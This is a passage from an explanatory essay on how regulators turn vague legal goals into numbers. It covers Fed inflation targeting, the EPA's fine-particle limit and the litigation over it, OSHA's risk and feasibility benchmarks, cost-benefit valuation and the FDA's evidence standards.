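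The following month the committee turned the strategy into conditions for raising its interest rate. It required maximum employment, and inflation that had reached 2 percent and was on course to exceed it moderately for some time. Inflation passed 2 percent in March 2021 and 4 percent that summer. The Fed kept its rate near zero and continued buying bonds until March 2022. It then raised the rate by 5.25 percentage points over 16 months. Inflation peaked at about 7 percent in the middle of 2022.

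The committee abandoned the make-up strategy in August 2025 and returned to ordinary inflation targeting. It kept the target at 2 percent, where it had been before and during the make-up strategy. The committee also dropped its statement that interest rates were likely to hit their floor more often than in the past, because rates had risen well above zero.

*The Federal Reserve's 2025 Monetary Policy Framework Review* (Reeve, 2025) summarises staff research suggesting that the change did little harm. In the staff's models, average targeting does better when rates are likely to hit their floor, but ordinary targeting nearly matches it if the bank also makes well-judged promises about future interest rates, known as forward guidance. In June 2026, Warsh's committee removed forward guidance from its statement as unsuited to current conditions. This is harmless with the rate near 4 percent, but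 would leave the Fed without either method if the rate returned to zero.

### Did the strategy delay the rate rises?

Critics blame the 2020 strategy for the Fed's late start. The financial writer Richter (2025), in *Powell Makes Room for Rate Cut*, wrote that average inflation targeting did great damage once inflation took off. The economists Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn made a more careful argument in 2023. They said the strategy was biased towards inflation because officials were supposed to make up for inflation that had been too low and worry only about employment that was too low, and that the September 2020 conditions then limited what the committee could do.

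Powell answered that the overshoot provision "proved irrelevant" because there was "nothing intentional or moderate" about the inflation that came. On this account, the Fed acted late because its forecast was wrong, not because of its strategy. But Powell conceded that the 2020 statement's emphasis on very low interest rates may have made it harder for the Fed to explain its response to high inflation.

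The averaging can't explain the whole delay. By the end of 2021 inflation had averaged about 2.5 percent over the previous five years, so there was no shortfall left to make up. The committee acknowledged this in December 2021, noting that inflation had exceeded 2 percent for some time. From then on, only the employment condition was holding the rate down. The averaging probably did matter earlier in 2021, since officials who wanted inflation somewhat above 2 percent had little reason to be alarmed when it reached that level.

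Other countries offer a rough comparison. Norway raised its rate in September 2021, New Zealand in October and Britain in December, all without a make-up strategy, while the euro area waited until July 2022. Inflation still peaked at 7.3 percent in New Zealand and above 11 percent in Britain. According to Reeve's summary, countries with different policy frameworks had similar experiences, which Fed staff attribute mainly to worldwide imbalances between supply and demand. Fed staff are not neutral judges of the Fed, but the lags in monetary policy support their view. If interest rates take one to two years to affect inflation, a Fed rate rise in the autumn of 2021 would have done little to lower the peak in mid-2022, though it could have lowered inflation in 2023.

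The strategy probably delayed the Fed's rate increases by some months, because the committee had written the overshoot into its conditions for raising rates. The strategy and those conditions probably account for only a small part of the inflation.

### Has inflation targeting lowered inflation?

Inflation fell sharply in most countries that adopted targets in the 1990s, but it also fell in countries that didn't. The economists Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Average inflation fell further in the seven, but it had also started higher there, and unusually high inflation tends to move back towards the average whatever a country does. Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for the starting point, they found no evidence that targeting had improved inflation, output or interest rates. Shu Lin and Haichun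 Ye reached a similar conclusion in 2007 by a different method, matching seven targeting countries with others that had looked about equally likely to adopt a target.

These comparisons unfairly favour the sceptics, because some of the countries without official targets behaved as if they had them. The FOMC had agreed privately in 1996 to bring inflation down to 2 percent, and Svensson notes that Germany's Bundesbank calculated its targets for money growth from an inflation goal of 2 percent. The studies therefore partly compare central banks that announced a number with central banks that had one but did not announce it. With only seven adopters, the studies could also easily miss an improvement of half a percentage point.

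The evidence for targeting looks stronger in poorer countries, but studies disagree. In 2005 the International Monetary Fund compared 13 emerging economies that had adopted targets with 29 that had not, and linked targeting to a 4.8-percentage-point larger fall in average inflation and to steadier inflation. But inflation was falling almost everywhere at the time, and governments that adopted targets often also repaired their budgets and gave their central banks more independence. Ricardo Brito and Brianne Bystedt studied 46 developing countries from 1980 to 2006 and accounted for changes common to all of them. They found no reliable improvement in inflation from targeting, and some sign of slower growth.

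There is stronger evidence that an announced target steadies people's expectations of inflation. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson used daily bond prices to see whether investors changed their long-run inflation forecasts when economic news came out. Investors did so in the United States, which then had no official target, but not in Sweden, which had one. Britain had had a target since 1992, but investors there kept reacting to the news until the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, after which they largely stopped. The target apparently steadied expectations more once investors trusted the institution responsible for meeting it.

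## From "protect the public health" to a limit on fine particles

The Environmental Protection Agency must define what counts as exceeding its limit on fine particles, whereas the Federal Reserve has never said how large a miss of its inflation target counts as failure. When an area exceeds the particle limit, the state must write a plan for cleaning the air, and large new factories there need stricter permits. Because of these legal consequences, the agency defines the limit to a tenth of a microgram and specifies which readings count and how to average them.

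Fine particles, or PM2.5, are specks of soot, dust and chemicals up to 2.5 micrometres across, about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair. Power plants, vehicles, wood stoves and wildfires produce them, and they are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In 1970, Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act that the head of the EPA must set standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The EPA has used that wording to justify an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1997, 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

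### The four elements of a standard

"Nine micrograms" means little by itself, because the air over a city changes from hour to hour and from street to street. An air-quality standard therefore has four elements. The indicator is the substance officials measure. The averaging time is the period each measurement covers, such as a day or a year. The form is the statistic officials calculate from those measurements, and the level is the number they compare that statistic with. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) set the present annual limit and left the 24-hour limit unchanged.

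| | Annual standard | 24-hour standard |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Mass of PM2.5 | Mass of PM2.5 |
| Averaging time | One year | 24 hours |
| Form | Average of three years' means | 98th percentile of each year's days, averaged over three years |
| Level | 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre (12.0 before 2024) | 35 micrograms per cubic metre |

The indicator, total particle mass, is a proxy for harm. A microgram of sea salt counts as much as a microgram of diesel soot, although they may not be equally harmful. The EPA uses total mass because researchers haven't been able to establish which components do the most damage.

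The form of a standard can matter as much as its level. If a monitor takes a reading every day, the 98th percentile is the eighth-highest reading of the year, so the seven worst days have no effect on the 24-hour result. For the annual standard, regulators average three years of annual means at each monitoring site, and the result must be no higher than 9.0 (State of Indiana, 2025).

| Monitor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year average | Limit of 12 | Limit of 9 |
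|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 9.6 | Meets | Exceeds |
| B | 9.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 9.0 | Meets | Meets |
| C | 12.9 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 12.2 | Exceeds | Exceeds |

Monitor A's area fails even though its latest year was below 9, while monitor B passes even though its first year was well above 9. Averaging over three years prevents one smoky summer from determining the result, but it also makes the result slow to reflect real changes in the air. Some monitors run only every third or sixth day, so the average can miss pollution on the days between.

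Until 2012, the EPA let some areas average the readings from several monitors. Two monitors reading 13 and 10 would have averaged 11.5 and met a limit of 12, even though people near the first monitor were breathing 13. Now each monitor has to meet the limit separately. Ending the averaging would have made the standard stricter in such places even if the limit had stayed the same.

### How a review produces a number

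The Administrator must base a standard on what the Act calls criteria, a written account of the latest scientific knowledge about a pollutant's effects. EPA staff prepare this account, known as an integrated science assessment, by reviewing published studies and grading the evidence for each kind of harm. For fine particles, they found that both short-term and long-term exposure cause early death and cardiovascular disease, and that long-term exposure is "likely" to cause respiratory illness, cancer and damage to the nervous system.

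In a second document, the policy assessment, staff work out what this evidence means for the four elements. They also estimate how many people would die early if every area only just met the existing limits, and how many fewer would die under stricter ones. The 2022 estimates suggested that the limits then in force could allow a substantial number of premature deaths, and that every stricter limit the staff modelled would prevent some of them. In most of the country the annual limit was the harder of the two to meet, so lowering it would do the most good.

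The EPA's panel of outside scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, reviews drafts of both documents and recommends a standard. The agency then publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. Michael Regan, President Biden's Administrator, began this process in June 2021. In January 2023 he proposed an annual limit between 9 and 10 and invited comments on anything from 8 to 11. He announced the final limit of 9 in February 2024.

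The committee's majority had recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10, and Regan chose the middle of that range. The majority also wanted to cut the 24-hour limit from 35 to between 25 and 30, but Regan kept it at 35. He found insufficient evidence against the existing limit and expected the lower annual limit to reduce pollution on the worst days as well. An Administrator can evidently accept the committee's advice on one limit and reject it on another in the same rule, if he gives reasons.

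### Twelve in 2020, nine in 2024

The most important evidence comes from studies of large populations, which test whether people exposed to more pollution die sooner, after allowing for factors such as age and income. Each study has a mean concentration, the average exposure of the people or places in it. Researchers are most confident of a link between pollution and death near that mean, because they have the most data there. But the mean is not a threshold below which air is safe, and some studies still find a link after leaving out all exposures above 12 micrograms per cubic meter.

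Andrew Wheeler, the Administrator at the end of President Trump's first term, kept the limit at 12 in December 2020. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these standards, set out his reasoning and Regan's in *Commonwealth of Kentucky, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) (*Kentucky v. EPA*). Wheeler stressed the uncertainties in the population studies and was wary of comparing any one study's mean directly with the limit. He preferred to look at the studies together, and noted that their means averaged 13.5. Since the limit was already below that, he saw no need to lower it. EPA staff had concluded that the evidence raised doubts about the limit, but most of the advisory committee at the time wanted to keep it.

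An average of study means is a questionable basis for deciding what level is safe. Suppose two equally good studies find that fine particles shorten lives, one in places with a mean of 10 and the other in places with a mean of 17. The average is 13.5, but harm at 17 is no reason to doubt the harm at 10. Wheeler's approach makes more sense if the studies with the lowest means are also the least reliable. Any single study may have failed to separate the effects of pollution from those of poverty or smoking, so a regulator who always relies on the study with the lowest mean will sometimes rely on a flawed one.

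Regan had newer studies, some of which dealt better with this problem. They included "accountability" studies, in which researchers check whether health improves after pollution falls. He also gave weight to studies that estimate exposure with hybrid models, which combine monitor readings with other data, such as satellite images, to cover places without monitors. He set the limit "somewhat below" 9.3, the lowest of the key American study means, instead of working from their average.

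Industry groups argued that Regan's own evidence pointed to 10. The limit applies to the monitor with the highest reading, and most people in an area breathe cleaner air than that. In the final rule, the EPA accepted that a limit 15 to 18 percent above the study means would generally keep exposures below the levels at which the evidence of harm was strongest. Applied to the study with a mean of 9.3, this gives

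9.3 × 1.15 ≈ 10.7 and 9.3 × 1.18 ≈ 11.0.

A limit of 10 would have been well below both figures. Regan answered that he wanted even the people living where pollution was worst to breathe air below the lowest study mean. By the same percentages, if the highest monitor in an area reads 9.0, the typical resident is exposed to about 7.7, well below all the key studies' averages. As the industry groups had shown, the study means alone did not justify a limit of 9, so Regan also relied on a decision about whom the limit should protect.

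The margin of safety is meant to cover harms that research has not yet established, and to protect groups at greater risk, such as children, older people and people with heart or lung disease. Regan allowed for it by choosing a limit below the lowest mean and applying that limit to the monitor with the highest readings. Because the EPA did not calculate a safe level and then subtract a margin, nobody can say exactly how many tenths of a microgram the margin accounts for.

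In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) lowered its annual guideline from 10 to 5 micrograms per cubic meter, well below the EPA's limit. Its experts looked at the lowest concentrations for which the studies had reasonable data, roughly the level below which only 5% of the people studied were exposed. The guideline does not bind governments. The WHO and the EPA used overlapping sets of studies, and much of the difference between their numbers comes from the statistic each took from them.

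| Decision | What it took from the studies | Value | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler, 2020 | Average of the study means | 13.5 | 12 |
| Regan, 2024 | Lowest mean in the key American studies | 9.3 | 9 |
| WHO, 2021 | Lowest concentrations with reasonable data | Between 4 and 5 | 5 |

Because the limit is tied to the mean particle levels in health studies, cleaner air can also lead to a lower limit. As the air improves, researchers study people who breathe cleaner air, and the means fall. If they keep finding harm, each new round of research supports lowering the limit again. That is reasonable as long as the harm is real, but it makes the limit depend partly on which particle levels scientists have been able to study so far.

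### What scientists could settle

By 2022 the scientific case against a limit of 12 was strong. Every member of the advisory committee thought the limit should come down, but they disagreed about how far. The majority recommended 8 to 10, and the minority 10 to 11. Both groups relied on the same studies but, as the EPA acknowledged, "weighed" them differently.

The committee's unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Regan had replaced most of its members in 2021. Only two people served on both the committee that split over the limit in 2019 and the one that agreed to lower it. One of them had earlier favoured keeping the limit at 12 but was persuaded by the newer research to change position. The votes don't show how much of the overall shift came from new studies and how much from new members.

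Studies alone could not have determined Regan's choice of 9 micrograms per cubic meter. If fine particles do some harm at every concentration, as the Supreme Court assumed in its 2001 *Whitman* decision, he had to decide how much remaining illness to accept. He also had to decide how far to trust the hybrid models, which is closer to a scientific question, but he could not wait for scientists to agree.

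The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant complained in 2004 that the EPA presents such choices as if science had made them, which spares it from defending a policy and lets it use different reasoning from one standard to the next. The change from an average of means to a lowest mean fits their complaint. In the 2024 rule, Regan did describe 9 as his "judgment" about how to weigh strong evidence against uncertainty. But he did not say how many early deaths a year he would have considered too many, which a critic would need to know to argue for 8 or 10.

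### Why costs may not count

In setting limits on fine particles, the EPA may not weigh the benefit of each further reduction against its cost, as most people would with a pollutant that has no safe level. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Whitman* that the Clean Air Act "unambiguously bars cost considerations" from these decisions.

Justice Scalia's opinion rests on the text of the Act, which told the Administrator to start from a document about the pollutant's effects on health and set the limit that health requires. Other parts of the Act mention cost explicitly, so its omission here was unlikely to be an oversight. The industry challengers argued that costs are themselves a health matter, because a rule that closes factories makes people poorer and poverty makes them ill. Scalia thought this effect so indirect, and so capable of cancelling out the direct benefits of clean air, that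 Congress would surely have mentioned it if it had wanted the agency to consider it. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the EPA could not consider costs, but added that the Act does not require it to remove every risk regardless of cost.

In 2015, the Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that a different provision, which told the agency to regulate power plants if "appropriate and necessary", did require some attention to cost. Scalia also wrote that opinion, and distinguished the cases by the wording of the two provisions.

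Costs matter after the agency has set the limit. States can consider them when deciding which sources of pollution to control, and the EPA can relax enforcement for areas that cannot meet the limit in time. The agency also estimates the costs and benefits of each new standard, but the Administrator may not use these estimates to set the limit. EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024) estimates the net benefits of the new limit at up to $46 billion in 2032, including up to 4,500 avoided premature deaths.

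There is a good argument for setting the limit without considering costs. The public gets a plain statement of how clean the air should be, and officials have to make any compromise over money openly, when they decide how fast to get there. But without a safe level, health alone gives an Administrator no reason to stop above zero. One who stops at 9 may have costs in mind and be unable to say so. Considering costs would not necessarily help polluters, though. The agency's economists estimated that a limit of 8 would bring larger net benefits than 9, so an Administrator who followed the cost-benefit analysis might well have chosen a stricter limit.

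### The EPA asks a court to strike down its own rule

Industry groups and several states challenged the 2024 limit soon after Regan issued it, and the EPA defended it before the D.C. Circuit that December. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the agency, now under Lee Zeldin, asked the court to wait while it reviewed the limit and said it intended to write a replacement. On November 24, 2025, it instead asked the court to strike the limit down and called any future rulemaking "irrelevant".

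To replace the limit by rulemaking, Zeldin would have had to explain, without mentioning costs, why a higher number still protects health, after a unanimous committee had said that 12 did not. If the court had struck the rule down, the limit would have gone back to 12 with no such explanation. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the request to strike down the rule as one of several in which the administration has asked judges to remove rules it no longer wants to defend. An agency is entitled to say that it has come to believe its rule is unlawful, but the court had to decide whether the agency was right.

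The EPA's main argument, which the industry groups and the states also made, was that an early revision of the limit needs a thorough review. The Act requires the Administrator to complete a "thorough review" of the science and the standards every five years, and the next sentence allows revisions "earlier or more frequently". Regan had revised the limit four years after Wheeler's decision, and his staff had written a supplement to the 2019 science assessment instead of a new one. The EPA, the industry groups and the states also argued that the agency should have considered costs when it decided whether to reopen the limit.

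On June 26, 2026, a unanimous panel rejected all of this in *Kentucky v. EPA*. The judges pointed out that Congress used the word "thorough" in the first sentence but not the second. The power to revise a standard also dates from 1970, seven years before Congress added the five-year review, and the judges saw no sign that Congress meant the later provision to restrict it. Requiring staff to review every relevant study again before any early revision would slow the agency just when new research called for a quick response.

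The court considered itself bound by *Whitman*, which bars the EPA from considering costs when it sets the limit. Letting costs influence the decision to reconsider the limit would have the same forbidden effect. The judges noted that the EPA had not even addressed that precedent. They also rejected the states' claim that Regan's real motives were climate policy and environmental justice, because they found no support for it in the record.

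The court deferred much more on the number itself. It interpreted the statute independently, as *Loper Bright* requires, but Congress had left the level to the Administrator's judgment. The judges therefore asked only whether Regan had considered the relevant factors and explained his decision. The court had several times before accepted limits set just below the lowest study mean. The judges did not find that 9 was correct, and they acknowledged that the evidence might support other conclusions. A future Administrator who gave a decent explanation could probably defend 10 on the same record, but 12 would be much harder to defend.

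The challengers have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which leads the business coalition, 25 states supported the petitions of August 28, 2026. The coalition wants the justices to decide whether an early revision requires a thorough review and whether the EPA must consider costs and attainability before making one. This request is narrower than asking them to overrule *Whitman*, because costs would still have no place in the regular five-year reviews even if the challengers won on both points. Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reported no decision on the petitions as of November 17.

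### From the limit to cleaner air

The limit has been in force since May 2024, but states have few new duties until the EPA designates which areas fail it. The agency had two years to do this but missed the deadline of February 7, 2026. Health and environmental groups sued in April, as did a coalition of state and local governments. On July 17 a federal judge in California ordered the agency to finish by February 6, 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026).

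EPA's *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS* records that the agency told the states on October 2 which areas it intends to designate. It had not announced final designations by early December. Some may depend on how accurate the monitors are. Jones describes concerns that a type common in the South and East reads too high, and states can ask the agency to exclude biased data. In a county with an average of 9.2, lowering the figure by a few tenths would bring it within the limit.

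Areas that fail to meet the limit usually have until the end of the sixth calendar year after designation to do so. When Indiana expected designations in February 2026, it gave 2032 as the earliest year states would probably have to comply. Designations in 2027 would move that to 2033.

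## Putting numbers on "significant risk", "feasible" and costs

The EPA may not consider cost when it limits fine particles in outdoor air, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can require only what industry can achieve when it limits what people breathe at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers serious damage to health from a toxic substance, even after regular exposure for a whole working life. The Act also defines a workplace standard as one that is "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make jobs safe. Judges, officials and economists have since attached numbers to these phrases.

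### One death in a thousand

In 1978 OSHA cut its limit on benzene, which is found in petrol and solvents and can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The known leukaemia deaths had followed much higher exposures. OSHA's policy was to presume that carcinogens have no safe level and to set the lowest limit industry could meet. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit 5–4 in the Benzene case.

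No opinion won a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so OSHA had to find that the existing limit left a "significant risk" before tightening it. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason, that Congress had given the agency no guidance on how much safety to require.

Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had one chance in a billion of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2 percent benzene had one chance in a thousand of being fatal, a reasonable person might well want to do something about it. The two risks are closer than they look, because the first is for a single drink and the second is for regular exposure. Five drinks a day for 70 years would add up to about 128,000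 drinks and a total risk of roughly 1 in 8,000.

Stevens added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA nevertheless adopted the higher figure as its working benchmark, and treats one extra death per thousand workers over a 45-year working life as significant.

A figure from the case shows how the calculation works. By an industry witness's estimate, the tighter benzene limit would save two lives every six years among 30,000 workers, or one life every three years. For each worker, that is a risk of

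1/3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 90,000 a year, and 45 × 1/90,000 = 1 in 2,000 over a working life.

This estimate is half the risk that OSHA now treats as significant. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million after all, and estimated that even this would leave about 10 extra deaths per thousand workers. The two estimates of the same hazard fell on opposite sides of the threshold, so having a clear threshold did little to settle the dispute over benzene.

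OSHA has since published such estimates for other substances. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, a 2016 note in the Harvard Law Review, collects several. For 1,3-butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, it reports 2.5 to 16.2 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers after 45 years of exposure at 2 parts per million, and about half as many at 1 part per million. If risk keeps falling in proportion to exposure, a limit between 0.12 and 0.77 parts per million would bring the risk down to one in a thousand. Unions asked for a limit of 0.2 parts per million, but OSHA chose 1.

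| Substance | OSHA's limit | Extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers after 45 years at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cadmium (1992) | 5 micrograms per cubic metre | 3 to 15 |
| 1,3-Butadiene (1996) | 1 part per million | 1.3 to 8.1 |
| Hexavalent chromium (2006) | 5 micrograms per cubic metre | 10 to 45 |

These figures overstate the danger to anyone who changes jobs or works in cleaner air than the limit allows. Still, all of them are above the benchmark, and OSHA called the remaining risk from butadiene and chromium "clearly significant". The benchmark determines when OSHA may act, and how far it goes depends on what is feasible.

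### What an industry can manage

In 1981 textile manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to make OSHA weigh the costs and benefits of its limit on cotton dust, which damages workers' lungs. The Court refused in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, the Cotton Dust case, reading "feasible" as "capable of being done". It reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable, so OSHA could not strike a different balance.

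Justice Lewis Powell had argued in the Benzene case that ignoring costs could leave workers less safe overall. He reasoned that thousands of substances pose significant risks, and an industry that spends heavily to reduce one risk by a speculative amount has less to spend on the rest. This is a good argument about how to spend a fixed safety budget, but it is weaker as a description of firms, which may not spend the money they save on benzene on other hazards.

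OSHA has two tests of feasibility, one of which is technological. A limit passes this test if ventilation, enclosures and better working habits can achieve it "in most operations most of the time". Courts let the agency count equipment that engineers have conceived but not yet perfected. In practice, it relies on controls that some firms already use, because it gets its evidence from site visits and industry surveys. Collecting that evidence takes a long time, and many limits from 1971 remain in force.

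OSHA presumes that a limit is economically feasible if it costs an industry less than 1 percent of its revenues and less than 10 percent of its profits. For an industry with revenues of $10 billion and profits of $600 million, a limit that costs $50 million a year passes, because that is 0.5 percent of revenues and 8.3 percent of profits. If the limit costs $80 million, that is 13.3 percent of profits, and OSHA has to look more closely at whether the industry could raise its prices or absorb the loss. The courts accept a limit that ruins some marginal firms if the industry survives and stays competitive.

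The economic test seldom determines how low OSHA can set a limit. The chromium limit cost 22 industries more than 10 percent of their profits, and OSHA still found it affordable in all of them. In most of these industries, work with chromium was a rare sideline that firms could drop. For each recent limit, the technological test has determined how low OSHA could go.

That test includes a judgment about respirators, the masks that filter a worker's air. OSHA requires workers to wear them where other controls fall short, but does not count them as a feasible way of meeting a lower limit. A chromium limit of 1 microgram would have put 9.5 percent of exposed employees in respirators, against 3.5 percent at the 5 micrograms OSHA chose. In its cadmium rule, the agency explained that respirators are uncomfortable and make it harder to talk and work. Those objections are reasonable, but an engineer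 has no special ability to decide how much discomfort is worth accepting for a lower risk of cancer.

### The price of a small risk

Many other regulators use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a rule's good and bad effects into money and compares the totals. To include deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life. It is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the reduction. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique by economists at a Washington research institute, gives a simple example. If people will pay $10 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, the value is

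$10 ÷ 1/100,000 = $1 million.

Economists infer the value of a statistical life from surveys and from choices such as taking a safer job or buying a safer car. The Department of Transportation put the value at $13.7 million for 2024. The EPA's long-standing figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars.

Analysts also discount benefits that arrive later, because money invested today would grow in the meantime. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)ᵗ now. Suppose a rule costs $800 million today. Because cancer develops slowly, the rule prevents ten cancer deaths a year from year 11 through year 20.

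| Value per death avoided | Discount rate | Benefits in today's money | Benefits minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.7 million | None | $1,370 million | +$570 million |
| $13.7 million | 3 percent | $870 million | +$70 million |
| $13.7 million | 7 percent | $489 million | −$311 million |
| $11.5 million | 3 percent | $730 million | −$70 million |

The rule saves the same hundred people in every row. At a 3 percent discount rate, it passes only if each death avoided is valued at $12.6 million or more, so it passes under one department's figure and fails under the other's.

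Some rules that OSHA has to issue would also fail a cost-benefit test. At $13.7 million a life, removing a one-in-a-thousand risk of death is worth $13,700 per worker, or about $300 a year over 45 years before discounting. A ventilation system that removed that risk for $1,000 per worker a year would cost more than this benefit, but under the Cotton Dust decision OSHA would still have to require it if the industry could afford it.

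### Leaving out the health benefits

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in a rule on gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that form fine particles in the air. The agency wrote in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It will keep estimating emissions in tons, and will value the health effects again once it is confident enough in its models.

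EPA (2024) had valued them for the proposed rule. The proposal was much stricter than the final rule, so the columns below compare two accounting methods more than two estimates of the same thing. Both columns cover 2025 to 2032, but the 2024 column uses a 2 percent discount rate and the 2026 column uses 3 percent.

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on operators' costs | $166 million more | $34 million to $87 million less |
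| Health benefits | $195 million or $674 million, from two sets of estimates | No value given |
| Harm from side effects, such as extra ammonia | $88 million or $169 million | No value given |
| Net result | −$59 million or +$340 million | Saving of $34 million to $87 million |

The final rule saves money mainly because it relaxes the limit for large, efficient turbines that run only part of the time, which burn less gas but emit more nitrogen oxides. The EPA counted the fuel savings over 30 years but tabulated emissions only through 2032, so readers can't tell from its analysis whether the savings are worth the pollution. By 2032, the rule will have cut nitrogen oxides by a total of about 765 tons or added about 220, depending on how many of these turbines companies build.

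The EPA's concern about uncertainty is reasonable. In 2024 it had no health values for turbines, so it used those for industrial boilers, power plants and gas pipelines. Each was a national average, although a ton of pollution does more harm near a city than in a desert. The EPA's high estimate of the benefits was more than three times its low one, and the benefits exceeded the costs only under the high estimate.

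But the width of the range is a reason to publish it. Resources for the Future points out that the EPA had published such ranges for decades, with outside experts reviewing its methods, and that costs are uncertain too. The agency did not hold costs to the same standard. It acknowledged that it had probably overestimated the costs of controls on smaller turbines, but still reported the net savings to three significant figures.

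The agency also questioned whether to count benefits in places that already meet its air-quality standards, which it described as the line between clean air and air with an unacceptable level of pollution. Michael Regan had claimed less for the standard in his 2024 rule, which did not treat 9 micrograms as a safe level.

When an analysis counts costs in dollars but puts no dollar value on health, repealing any rule that requires spending to reduce particles looks like a gain. The EPA repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants in February 2026. National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reports that the agency estimated savings of $69 million to $78 million a year and put no dollar value on the health effects. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates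 that repealing standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion in harm from air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits.

Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports an EPA spokesperson's reply that "not monetizing" does not mean "not considering or not valuing" health. An Administrator can give weight to something without pricing it, but courts may ask for evidence that the Administrator did so, since an agency acts unlawfully if it entirely ignores an important part of a problem. Environmental groups have challenged both rules, and the oil and gas industry has also challenged the turbine rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026).

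### From two drug trials to one

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a new drug only if there is "substantial evidence" that it works. The law describes this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and for decades the agency took the plural to mean at least two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence". The agency still usually expected two until February 2026, when its leaders announced that one would be the default, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* recounts.

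The case for two trials is partly arithmetical. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has at most a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial by luck, and at most a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. The effect on patients depends on how many of the tested drugs work. The table assumes 1,000 drugs and trials that detect a working drug 90 percent of the time.

| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
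|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7 percent |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1 percent |
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20 percent |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7 percent |

A second trial rejects nearly all the useless drugs that passed the first, but also a tenth of the working ones, and patients have to wait for it. One trial may be enough when most candidates are promising, but it lets through too many useless drugs when few are.

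The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 follows this logic. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the 1-in-40 standard may be too lax for a drug that already seemed unlikely to work, while a weaker result may be acceptable where other evidence is strong. That evidence could come from trials in a related disease, from similar drugs, or from records of how patients fare without treatment. The law firm expects the change to shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The draft was open for comment until September 22.

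The change will matter most for common diseases, since the FDA already approved many cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial, as AJMC notes. It is sensible to adjust the evidence to the drug, but companies and patient groups, who could easily check whether the FDA had asked for two trials, will find it much harder to check whether officials judged the confirmatory evidence correctly.

### Do the numbers hide the judgments?

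The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman argued in their 2004 book *Priceless* that cost-benefit analysis hides moral choices behind arithmetic. The value of a statistical life supports their argument. Poorer people can pay less to avoid a risk, so a value based strictly on what each group would pay would count their lives for less. Agencies avoid this by using one figure for everybody, but a reader who sees only "$13.7 million" would not know that they had made this moral choice.

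Both sides of the dispute appear in the Benzene case. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, warned that agencies without good data would have to "deceive the public" with meaningless findings of significance. He also wrote that facts can at most show how large a risk is, not whether people should tolerate it. Stevens agreed with the second point and accepted that OSHA would decide what counts as significant "largely on policy considerations". On this view, the number records a policy choice that someone has to make anyway.

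The defence is strongest where outsiders can change the number and redo the calculation. Anyone who thinks 7 percent is too high a discount rate for human lives can recalculate the cancer example at 3 percent and see that the result changes. OSHA's published risk estimates let unions show how much risk remained under the butadiene limit. The defence is weaker for the respirator policy, because the judgment is part of the definition of "technologically feasible", where few people would think to look for it.

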